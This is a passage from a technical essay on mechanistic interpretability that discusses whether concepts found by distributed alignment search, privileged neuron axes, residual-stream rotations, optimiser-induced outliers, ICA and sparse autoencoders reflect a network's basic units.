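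The paper suggests checking such results by moving the altered activation to the nearest point between natural A activations. In the example this removes the effect, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. But the nearest point is the average of the two A activations, and the network does not answer "A" for that average either, so staying between natural activations does not guarantee natural behaviour. The check would have rejected any intervention that led to that average.

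An altered activation can also cause problems that the original test does not reveal. In an extended version of the same network, the intervention produces "A" in some contexts but a third answer, "C", in others where the network would not normally produce "C". Nobody can test every context, so the paper recommends repeating the interventions in different contexts and reporting how far they depart from natural activations.

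### Objectives with a target

If the ordinary objective favours excessive effects, one can train the search to match a target effect instead. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to minimise the squared difference between the effect of each swap and the total effect of the input. At the readout, the resulting effect differed from the total by a median of 3.0%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested CDAS, a method from Bao and colleagues (2026), which they describe as making the same swap as DAS but training it to reproduce the model's whole distribution of next-word probabilities on the source input. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. This objective gives no reward for making the right answer more probable than it is on the source input. The median effect of CDAS at the readout was between 0.91 and 1.06 times the total, depending on the model, although individual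 cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95.

Both targets are less suitable inside the network, where a single place often produces only a small part of the total effect. Whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,630 places. CDAS changed the output significantly more than whole-state patching at 3,720 of these, the squared error at 4,354, and ordinary DAS at 4,300. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the effect of whole-state patching at each place as the target, the learned effects came close to it, which removed most of the excess. This agreement is not evidence that the direction is right, because the search was trained to produce it.

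A target can also be an activation. The paper on divergent activations adds a penalty to the DAS loss:

Total loss = DAS loss + ε·[½‖h* − t‖² − ½cos(h*, t)]

Here h* is the activation after the swap, t is the average of natural activations that have the desired values of all the variables, cos is the cosine of the angle between h* and t, and ε sets the strength of the penalty. In the price task, a small ε brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. On artificial data, a version that used only the penalty reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and transferred better to classes unseen in training. The paper cautions that a smaller divergence does not rule out an active hidden pathway. The method also needs natural inputs with each combination of values, and it takes those values from the high-level causal model, so an incorrect model would give incorrect targets.

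In the three-neuron network, swapping along any of the four directions in the table gives the output x′, so we cannot pick between them by specifying a target output. We can by specifying a target activation. The source input naturally produces the activation (x′, 0, x′), and the only swap along a single direction that reaches it is the one along (1, 0, 1)/√2. This direction is neither the third neuron nor the illusory direction, and 90% of its squared length is disconnected. The only direction with no disconnected part is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and swapping along it activates the dormant second neuron.

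## What makes some axes special to a network, and are concepts on them more basic?

Swaps alone give no reason to call any one direction in the three-neuron network special to the network, but a network's design might. If a network handles certain axes differently from all others, that is a reason to call a concept on one of those axes basic, and it doesn't apply to a concept found by rotation.

### How a non-linear function singles out axes

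Most networks alternate between multiplying by a weight matrix, which takes weighted sums of all the coordinates, and applying a non-linear function such as a ReLU. Only the non-linear function depends on the axes, because it changes each coordinate separately.

A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), for example, but has no effect on the same point after a turn of 45 degrees. A function f treats all axes alike only if

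R⁻¹f(Rx) = f(x)

for every rotation R and every point x. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that a function applied to each coordinate separately passes this test only if it is linear.

We can reorder a ReLU layer's neurons along with their weights, or double a neuron's value and halve its outgoing weights, without changing the layer's output. A ReLU therefore fixes the directions of the axes but not their order or scale.

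Non-linearity alone does not single out axes. A function that scales an activation by a factor that depends on the activation's length is non-linear, but it passes the test because rotations preserve length. Attention passes for a similar reason. A head computes how strongly to attend to a position by multiplying a query vector and a key vector coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. Rotating both vectors together does not change this sum.

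The algebra shows that the network treats some axes differently, but not that training makes use of them. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether it does by moving the axes. Bird designed activation functions that apply tanh, another common non-linear function, along directions other than the original coordinates. One layer of 24 neurons had 48 such directions. Bird then trained small autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, using gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation, so that nothing else would favour particular axes.

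Bird swept a cone, about 26 degrees wide on each side, through the plane of every pair of new axes and measured the share of activations inside it. After training, the share peaked where the cone pointed along the new axes, and activations did not gather around the original neurons. The peaks contained around 90% of the activations in some planes and almost none in many others. This is good evidence that the activation function can determine where activations gather, at least in small networks. It is weaker evidence about concepts, since activations can cluster around an axis without that axis representing any one concept.

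### Why the residual stream can be rotated

The non-linear function of an MLP layer acts on the layer's hidden neurons and never directly on the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside, such a layer updates the stream x by

x_new = x + W_out f(W_in x)

where W_in reads from the stream, f acts on each hidden neuron, and W_out writes the result back. Suppose we rotate the stream by Q, and replace W_in with W_in Q⁻¹ and W_out with Q W_out. The hidden neurons now receive W_in Q⁻¹Qx, which is W_in x, exactly as before. The new stream is

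Qx + Q W_out f(W_in x) = Q x_new

so the next layer receives the old stream in rotated form, and we can adjust its weights in the same way. As *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) explains, if the input and output embeddings absorb the rotation too, the resulting network has different weights but the same output for every input. Nothing in this design gives the first coordinate of the stream a different status from any other direction.

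Normalisation complicates this slightly. Before passing the stream to a layer, most transformers divide it by a measure of its size, which rotation does not change, and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Gains of 2 and 1 turn (1, 1) into (2, 1). If we first rotate (1, 1) onto the first axis, then apply the gains and rotate back, we get (2, 2), so the effect of the gains depends on the axes. But the gains are linear, and in most current designs we can multiply them into the weights applied next, which restores the symmetry. This does not work for BERT, because it normalises the stream itself after each addition rather than a copy of it.

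### How an optimiser singles out axes

Two networks that differ only by such a rotation compute the same function, but training can make their functions differ. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. If the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1), Adam changes both weights by the same amount, so it steps along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (3.16, 0) and Adam steps along that axis, which is the direction (3, 1) in the original axes. Plain gradient descent steps along (3, 1) in both cases. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) notes that the symmetry exists when the network runs, but not generally while it trains.

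Singh worked out which optimisers keep the symmetry. If an optimiser uses only the current gradient matrix G, it treats all rotations alike exactly when

update = H(GGᵀ)G

for some matrix-valued function H. A rotation turns G into GQ, and since QQᵀ is the identity, GGᵀ stays the same. Gradient descent has this form, with H a constant. So does the core step of Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales the gradient matrix as a whole until all its non-zero singular values (which measure how strongly it stretches different directions) equal 1. Adam does not, because it squares each entry separately.

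Singh confirmed the prediction inside attention heads, where queries and keys can be rotated together. He trained pairs of small transformers whose starting weights differed only by such a rotation. Under Adam, the outputs of each pair diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as much as those of pairs whose starting weights differed only by tiny random noise. By the end of training, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the pairs that differed by noise. The experiment did not cover the residual stream, but the same algebra applies there.

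### Outliers in the residual stream

Researchers noticed a sign of this effect before they understood it. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This surprised Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, 2023), because a large feature pointing in a random direction should spread over many coordinates. In their own 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates.

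They measured the effect by kurtosis, which shows how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

kurtosis = average of ((X − μ)/σ)⁴

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. It is 3 for a normal distribution, and the coordinates of an activation built from randomly oriented features should be close to normal. The model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

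Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the outliers. Replacing the normalisation with a version that has only one gain for all coordinates did not remove them. Rounding errors were not responsible either, since rotating a finished model barely changed its loss. The researchers also trained models with fixed rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. When all layers shared one rotation, the model trained as well as before. This was nearly guaranteed because the rotations cancel between any two layers, so apart from rounding it is the original training run in different coordinates. A more informative test used a separate rotation at each place. The model again trained equally well, but the outliers almost disappeared. The model does not need the outliers, which seem to arise because all layers share the same axes.

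That left Adam as the most likely cause, though Elhage and colleagues did not consider the question settled. A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, compared Adam with plain gradient descent, and Diego Caples later commented that a model trained by gradient descent has no privileged basis. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) provides more direct evidence by introducing a variant of Adam that computes its running averages in rotated axes, which effectively eliminates the outliers. The variant still scales each coordinate separately, so the result points to the choice of axes as the cause, rather than some other difference between Adam and gradient descent.

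Adam also benefits from the axes it favours. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well when they randomly rotate the parameter space. The separate rotations tested in 2023 did no harm, which may be because Adam benefits mainly from axes outside the residual stream, such as those of the hidden neurons. Neither experiment tests that explanation directly.

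### What newer optimisers change

If Adam causes the outliers, Muon should prevent them. This matters in practice because developers now use Muon for production systems such as Kimi and GLM, according to *MUON+* (2026). However, *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that developers typically still use Adam for some parameters, such as embeddings.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that replacing Adam with Muon is not enough to remove outliers. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also gave the normalisation a single gain for all coordinates and added learned matrices next to the embeddings to spread out extreme values that arise there. With all three changes, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, against 1,818.56 with Adam. Four other versions trained with Muon had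 values between about 67 and 1,575. Having no special coordinates barely lowered the model's performance. It averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model.

This result helps to interpret the one from 2023. Removing the separate gains made no difference then, but Adam was still favouring the same axes. When several parts of a design favour the same axes, removing one may have no visible effect. Researchers therefore need to check each model to know whether the coordinates of its residual stream are special.

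### Do separately trained models share axes?

Models trained on the same data can use the coordinates of the residual stream differently, which suggests that these coordinates are not natural units. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m that started from different random weights. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. After McCann applied the rotation that best maps one copy's activations onto the other's, the SAE worked almost as well as on its own model.

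McCann concludes that the copies compute the same function in axes that differ by a uniformly random rotation. The distance between the fitted rotation matrices and the identity matrix was within 0.1% of √(2 × 512), or 32, the approximate distance expected for a random rotation of 512 axes. The eigenvalues of the fitted matrices also had the distribution expected of random rotations.

Neither test rules out the more modest explanation that the copies use the same kind of special axes but number them differently. A random shuffle of 512 coordinates leaves one of them in place on average, so its distance from the identity is about √(1,024 − 2), or 31.97. Its eigenvalues are also spread almost evenly around a circle, and an SAE would fail on shuffled coordinates too. This alternative is serious because Adam treats all reorderings of the coordinates alike. The individual entries of the matrix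 would distinguish the two cases, because each row of a shuffle has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, while each row of a random rotation has 512 entries with a typical size of about 0.04.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) changed the axes by training 12-layer transformers with a fixed rotation inserted partway through the residual stream. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models reached the same quality. In another experiment, Oskin chose a basis at random before training and rewarded the earlier layers for keeping their activations uncorrelated along its axes. The models adopted the basis with no loss in quality. These comparisons exclude runs that failed to converge, which were common. Only five of nine ordinary runs produced a usable model. Even within one ordinary model, the directions of concepts turned by about 29 degrees from each layer to the next.

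A trained network can still respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Oskin rotated the values that attention heads pass between positions by 10 degrees towards the output directions the model uses to predict the next word. This did 64 times as much damage as rotating them by the same angle in a random direction. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that activity in the stream is organised around the output direction of the predicted word.

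Such directions are special because of what the trained weights do with them. They don't have to lie along any coordinate axis, and if we rotated the entire network, they would rotate with it. A subspace found by DAS can line up with such a direction. For example, the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues found for the order of the two names is close to the one that most strongly redirects the name-picking heads.

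### The argument from elementwise computation

The argument for treating concepts on privileged axes as more basic is that a network's non-linear steps act along those axes. A network needs non-linear steps to compute anything more complicated than a weighted sum, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single one. In an MLP layer, these steps act on each hidden neuron separately, so if a concept is spread over several neurons, no non-linear step in that layer acts on the concept itself. The layer computes pieces of the concept that later weights have to combine, and on this view those pieces are what the network treats as basic.

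Two neurons like those in Geiger's hand-built network, which compare two numbers a and b, illustrate the argument:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

The sum h₁ + h₂ equals |a − b|, which is zero exactly when the numbers match. The position along the rotated direction (1, 1)/√2 therefore determines whether they match. Neither neuron alone is enough, since h₁ is also zero when a is smaller than b. But each neuron has a simpler meaning, which is how far one particular number exceeds the other.

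Swapping values between activations shows that the rotated direction does not have the same status as the neurons. Suppose a − b = 2, so the activation is (2, 0), and we replace its component along (1, 1)/√2 with that of a matching pair. The result is (1, −1). Its entries sum to zero, so a later layer that reads the sum will register a match, but a ReLU cannot output −1. Swapping both neurons' values instead gives (0, 0), the activation that a matching pair produces.

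If hidden neurons are the natural parts, explaining a behaviour should also take fewer neurons than arbitrary coordinates. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for circuits, small sets of parts that preserve the model's behaviour when all other parts are held at their average values. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of what an MLP layer writes to the residual stream. With a better method for ranking the neurons, about 200 of them reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and circuits of dictionary features were no smaller.

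Arora and colleagues suggest that hidden neurons do better than output coordinates because the neurons' axes are privileged. That is plausible, but the two sets of coordinates also differ in other ways. For instance, the most influential output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the influential neurons were spread more evenly through the model. Rotating the hidden activations and then counting how many coordinates a circuit needs would test the explanation more directly.

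They also found that single neurons can have a large and intelligible effect. For most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling one neuron in layer 23 changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

### Two replies

The first difficulty is that neurons on privileged axes often respond to several concepts. One neuron in the circuits for verb agreement is positive for the English pronoun "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is positive at the end of English phrases that join two names, and negative for plural forms in other languages. These neurons could still be the network's primitives, even if human vocabulary doesn't fit them, but that would only make them basic parts of the computation, and a basic part need not stand for any concept.

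The other difficulty is that the next layer's weights can read any direction equally well. Reading h₁ + h₂ is no harder than reading h₁ alone, because both are weighted sums. A hidden neuron also takes a weighted sum of thousands of residual coordinates before its non-linear step. If being built by a weighted sum disqualified a concept from being basic, it would also disqualify whatever the neurons represent.

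The defender can answer that a neuron applies a non-linear function to its sum, whereas the rotated direction is only a sum. That is true within one layer. In the next, however, a neuron could compute

ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂)

which is largest when a and b match. Equality would then have a neuron of its own, one layer after it first became available along a rotated direction. It would be odd if it became a basic concept only at that point, given that the later neuron has to read it from the earlier layer.

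The claim about reading assumes that a neuron can read from any number of coordinates. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with almost all weights forced to zero, so that each neuron can read from or write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. No single neuron in these models can read or write a direction spread over all the coordinates. Rotating the residual stream would also make the sparse weight matrices dense, so the stream can't be rotated freely as it usually can. Single neurons and single residual coordinates in these models often correspond to natural concepts, but making the weights sparser makes the models less capable. The reply still holds for ordinary language models, which have no such restriction.

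### Where in the network the axes matter

Whether it counts against a concept that it lies off the original axes depends on where the search took place. McCann lists the changes that leave the output of a transformer the same, if it has ReLU layers and no bias terms:

| Place | Changes that leave the output the same | Does the design fix the axes? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Any rotation, once the weights have absorbed the gains | No, though training may favour some |
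| Queries and keys in one attention head | Any rotation of both together | No, though training may favour some |
| Values and outputs in one attention head | Any rotation of both together | No, though training may favour some |
| Hidden neurons of an MLP layer | Reordering and positive rescaling | Yes |

Many searches in language models, including the one in Alpaca, target the residual stream. Its design gives no reason to expect a single coordinate to carry a concept, so we learn little about the concept if none does. The equality network is a harder case for defenders of rotated subspaces, because every layer applies a ReLU to its neurons and equality still lies off their axes. The direction for name order in GPT-2's MLP layer is hard for the same reason, since it is spread over hidden neurons.

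Layers exchange most of their information through the residual stream. Requiring basic concepts to lie on privileged axes could rule out every concept in the stream, and therefore most of that information. A more sensible version of the requirement would trace each concept to the hidden neurons that write or read it.

Some concepts affect a network's output by a route that doesn't pass through such neurons. In GPT-2's name task, attention heads write the signal for name order into the residual stream, and later heads read it through their queries. The design allows the values in the first heads, the stream, and the queries in the later heads to be rotated. The non-linear function in attention acts on the scores for different positions, not on the coordinates of the signal. The design fixes no axis along this route, so requiring one cannot help decide whether name order is a basic concept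 for GPT-2.

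## Must a basic concept be sparse, or shorten the description of the network?

A network's design may permit any rotation of its axes while the activations themselves still favour some axes over others. Suppose the activations form a round cloud in the plane, thinning out from the centre equally in every direction. The cloud looks the same however we turn the axes, so we can't tell from its shape where any concept lies. Suppose instead that two concepts lie on perpendicular axes and that each is usually absent. Most activations then sit at the origin, and nearly all the others lie on one axis or the other, forming a cross whose arms show where to draw the axes.

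### Why rare concepts single out axes

We can measure how well a set of axes fits by adding up each point's coordinates, ignoring minus signs. The point (1, 0) has a sum of 1. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, its coordinates become (0.71, −0.71) and the sum rises to 1.41, although the point is still at distance 1 from the origin. The sums are small when the points cluster on the axes.

Inputs that contain both concepts have the opposite effect. Their coordinates are (1, 1) on the concepts' own axes, with a sum of 2, and (1.41, 0) on the turned axes, with a sum of 1.41. If each concept is present with probability p, independently of the other, the average sums are

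own axes: 2p

turned axes: 1.41 (2p − p²)

because on the turned axes every input with at least one concept has a sum of 1.41. When each concept is present on 1% of inputs, the turned axes have a sum 41% larger. At 50% the difference is only 6%, and above about 59% the turned axes have the smaller sum. Sparsity can therefore choose between rotations, but only if the concepts are rare enough.

### Recovering independent sources

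Independent component analysis (ICA) is the branch of statistics that studies when data determine their own axes. It assumes that the observed numbers x are weighted sums of hidden sources s,

x = As

as when several microphones each record a different mixture of the same voices. Pierre Comon proved the main theorem in 1994. As Wang and Seigal (2024) state it in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, it covers sources that vary independently of each other and a mixing matrix A that has an inverse. The distribution of x then determines A, apart from the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian, meaning that its values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

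The exception arises because the cloud is round. Forré (2026) notes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that rotating independent Gaussian sources with equal spread leaves their distribution unchanged. Darmois and Skitovich proved that if two weighted sums of independent sources are themselves independent, every source that appears in both must be Gaussian. Measuring non-Gaussian sources along the wrong axes therefore gives coordinates that depend on each other. In the cross, for example, if one rotated coordinate is 0.71, the other must be 0.71 or −0.71.

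ICA does not require sparsity, since any non-Gaussian shape will do. The review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes a method that searches for the weighted sums whose values are as far from Gaussian as possible, and calls ICA a "factor rotation" when it follows a standard step that reduces the data's dimensions. But the theorem also assumes linear mixing, independent sources and perfect knowledge of the distribution. Concepts in language are seldom independent. For example, a text that mentions a scientist is more likely than most to mention a university.

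### More concepts than dimensions

The theorem in its basic form also assumes no more sources than dimensions, and networks can break this rule by using superposition, which means storing more concepts than the activation space has dimensions. In the smallest case, a single number h stores two concepts x₁ and x₂:

h = x₁ − x₂

If only one concept is present, applying a ReLU to h recovers x₁, and applying one to −h recovers x₂. If both are present with value 1, h is 0 and neither is recovered. This happens on one input in 10,000 if each concept is independently present 1% of the time, but on one in four if each is present half the time.

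Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to compress five concepts into two numbers and then restore them. When every concept was always active, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

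No rotation can give five concepts separate perpendicular axes in a plane. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so moving an activation by 1 along one of them also moves it by 0.31 along each neighbour. Swapping one concept will disturb the others, so concepts in superposition are not separately swappable in the strict sense, although a later ReLU may filter out small disturbances.

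The directions may still be recoverable. Wang and Seigal cite an earlier result that, if no source is Gaussian, the directions are identifiable as long as no two lie on the same line. (The opposite pairs in the 80% case fail this condition.) They proved that, if one source is Gaussian, the directions of up to n(n − 1)/2 sources can be identified in n dimensions, for n ≥ 2 and almost every mixing matrix. For the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 Small, that limit is 294,528 sources. But knowing the directions does not reveal how much of each source is present, because different combinations can produce the same activation. Assuming that few sources are active at once often removes this ambiguity too.

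Sparse autoencoders put that assumption into practice. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

where ĥ is the reconstructed activation, the z's are the coefficients of the dictionary features, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Each dictionary direction has length 1, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by using longer directions and smaller coefficients. For the point (1, 0) in the cross, a dictionary with the right directions pays a penalty of λ, and one turned by 45 degrees pays 1.41λ for an equally good reconstruction. Repeated over many activations, this difference moves the dictionary towards the arms of the cross. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty term and simply sets all but the k largest coefficients to zero.

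### The shortest description

Taken to its limit, sparsity rewards a useless dictionary that has one entry for every activation ever seen, so that only one coefficient is ever active. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggest choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description instead. Imagine sending activations to someone who already has the dictionary. If a concept is present with probability p, saying whether it is present costs on average

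H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. A concept present on 1% of inputs costs 0.08 bits, and one present on half of them costs 1 bit, so a dozen of the rare concepts are about as cheap as one common one.

When coefficients are graded rather than yes or no, the sender also has to transmit their values. For L active entries out of D, with B bits per value, the message takes at most about L(B + log₂ D) bits. An SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 needs about 1,405 bits per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 neurons. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one entry per possible text, but they multiply two terms that their formula adds. The correct total is about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description, though it reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the alternatives reproduce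 all of it.

Sparsity and description length can disagree about whether a combination of two concepts deserves its own entry. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. One dictionary has an entry for each, and the other has separate entries for "only A", "only B" and "both":

| How often A and B occur together | Dictionary | Average number of active entries | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
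| 1% of inputs (independent) | Only A, only B, both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% of inputs | Only A, only B, both | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The three-entry dictionary is always sparser, but it gives the shorter description only when A and B occur together on more than about 2.5% of inputs, which is two and a half times the rate expected by chance. On images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that the shortest description used features resembling pen strokes, whereas sparser dictionaries stored nearly whole digits.

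Minimizing description length does not always favour separate entries for simple concepts, however. If the three colours and three shapes are equally common and colour is independent of shape, encoding each entry separately takes 5.51 bits with six simple entries but only 4.53 with nine compound entries such as "blue square". The simple dictionary takes more because the code uses bits to record "not red" even after it has recorded "blue". A code that avoids this waste takes 3.17 bits with either dictionary, and the only reason left to prefer the simple one is that it has fewer directions to store.

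The same principle can apply to weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into components and defines the network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour on each input. A component need not line up with neurons. In the two-neuron network, the weights that carry p to both neurons could form one component, and those that carry q could form another. The description for an input with p = 0 would then not need p's component, even though p has no neuron of its own.

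### Concepts that are true half the time

Equality is a poor candidate for a sparsity test because it is not rare. The pairwise circuit stores the left and right equalities as l and r, each +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. If each pair matches on half the inputs, independently of the other, the activations fall equally often on the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1). Turning the axes by 45 degrees puts every corner on an axis, at (±1.41, 0) or (0, ±1.41).

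| Measure | Axes of l and r | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum of coordinate sizes | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average number of non-zero coordinates | 2 | 1 |
| Bits to encode the coordinates separately | 2 | 3 |
| Kurtosis of each coordinate | 1 | 2 |

The turned axes, which mix the two equalities, are sparser by both measures. Description length favours l and r. ICA does too, because their kurtosis of 1 is further from the Gaussian value of 3 than the turned axes' kurtosis of 2. If the circuit used 0 instead of −1 for a mismatch, the sum of coordinate sizes would be smaller for l and r, but only slightly (1 against 1.06). The result of the sparsity test therefore depends on where the network puts zero, which has nothing to do with whether equality is one of its units.

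Description length supports treating equality as basic only in comparison with axes that mix it with something else. Equality by itself takes a full bit to encode, the most a yes-or-no variable can take, so description length doesn't distinguish it from any other variable that divides the inputs in half.

Language models also contain directions that are active much of the time. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense dictionary features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and which many researchers had suspected were by-products of training. They removed the subspace spanned by these features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the rest. It learned hardly any dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again.

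The dense features mostly came in pairs with opposite directions, because SAE coefficients cannot be negative and so a line with two meaningful ends needs two entries. Equality stored as +1 and −1 would need such a pair, and one of the two would always be active. Some dense features track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which matters for predicting almost any token. In another case, removing a single direction changed how certain the model was about the next token. These results are strong evidence against requiring basic concepts to be sparse, though sparsity may still be a useful guide to rare concepts.

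### Do dictionaries find the same units twice?

If sparse directions are a network's natural units, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They then paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if the weights that detect it and its dictionary direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

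Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one. Many of these had clear meanings, so one SAE can miss concepts that another finds.

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its contents. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features and found that 657 features in the larger one, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so it had been incomplete. But larger dictionaries also contain more compounds. The SAE that split "Einstein" into simpler features was applied to a whole dictionary of 49,152 directions and approximated each as a sum of about four simpler ones. These sums accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts do not fully make up the compounds. Still, a language model given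 descriptions of the parts picked the right compound from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

Defenders of SAEs reply that these problems have remedies. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, and report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. This is compatible with the 30% on Llama, because their score averages the similarity of matched features, whereas the 30% counts how many pass a threshold. For example, a dictionary in which three quarters of features match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.2 would also score 0.80.

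Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing a set of stable features damaged the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Standard SAEs with the penalty term had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

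Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features occupy similar subspaces from one SAE to the next, even though their individual directions differ. In an artificial example of how this can happen, they built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, where 80 were spread across the whole space and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but a direction in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With so many directions in one plane, different sets of axes describe that plane about equally well.

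In such cases the plane is a better candidate for a unit than any line inside it, which supports those who look for rotated subspaces. But the evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the artificial example. By one measure, GPT-2's unstable features span about 60% of the dimensions, and two subspaces of that size overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

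### Sparsity in the data, not the network

A stable, sparse direction may still reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. Most words are rare, and random layers can preserve that pattern. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature from examples, then tested whether the description was good enough to identify the words that activate the feature. In many settings, features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when every token received new random numbers as input each time it appeared.

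However, most features in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas the later layers of trained networks had features that responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues conclude that good scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found something the network learned. Stability is a better test here. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although the descriptions still scored well.

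In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 dictionary entries. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common directions. All four reproduced 71% of the variance, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has the right entries.

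They also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping parts of each SAE random. These scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs, for example 0.87 against 0.90 on the quality of descriptions. In one version, each dictionary direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, so this constraint is weaker than it seems. But versions in which the directions, or the weights that detect them, stayed completely fixed were also competitive. We therefore cannot use the usual scores to determine whether an SAE has found a network's units.

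### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

Sparsity in the weights can single out axes even when every concept is common. In the two-neuron network, all four weights from p and q to the neurons are non-zero. If we rotate the axes by 20 degrees, each input has its own coordinate and only two non-zero weights remain, however often p and q are true. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) uses this idea to recover Gaussian sources, which ordinary ICA cannot do. Rotating the sources leaves the data unchanged, but if the true mixing matrix is sparse in the right way, every rotation adds non-zero entries.

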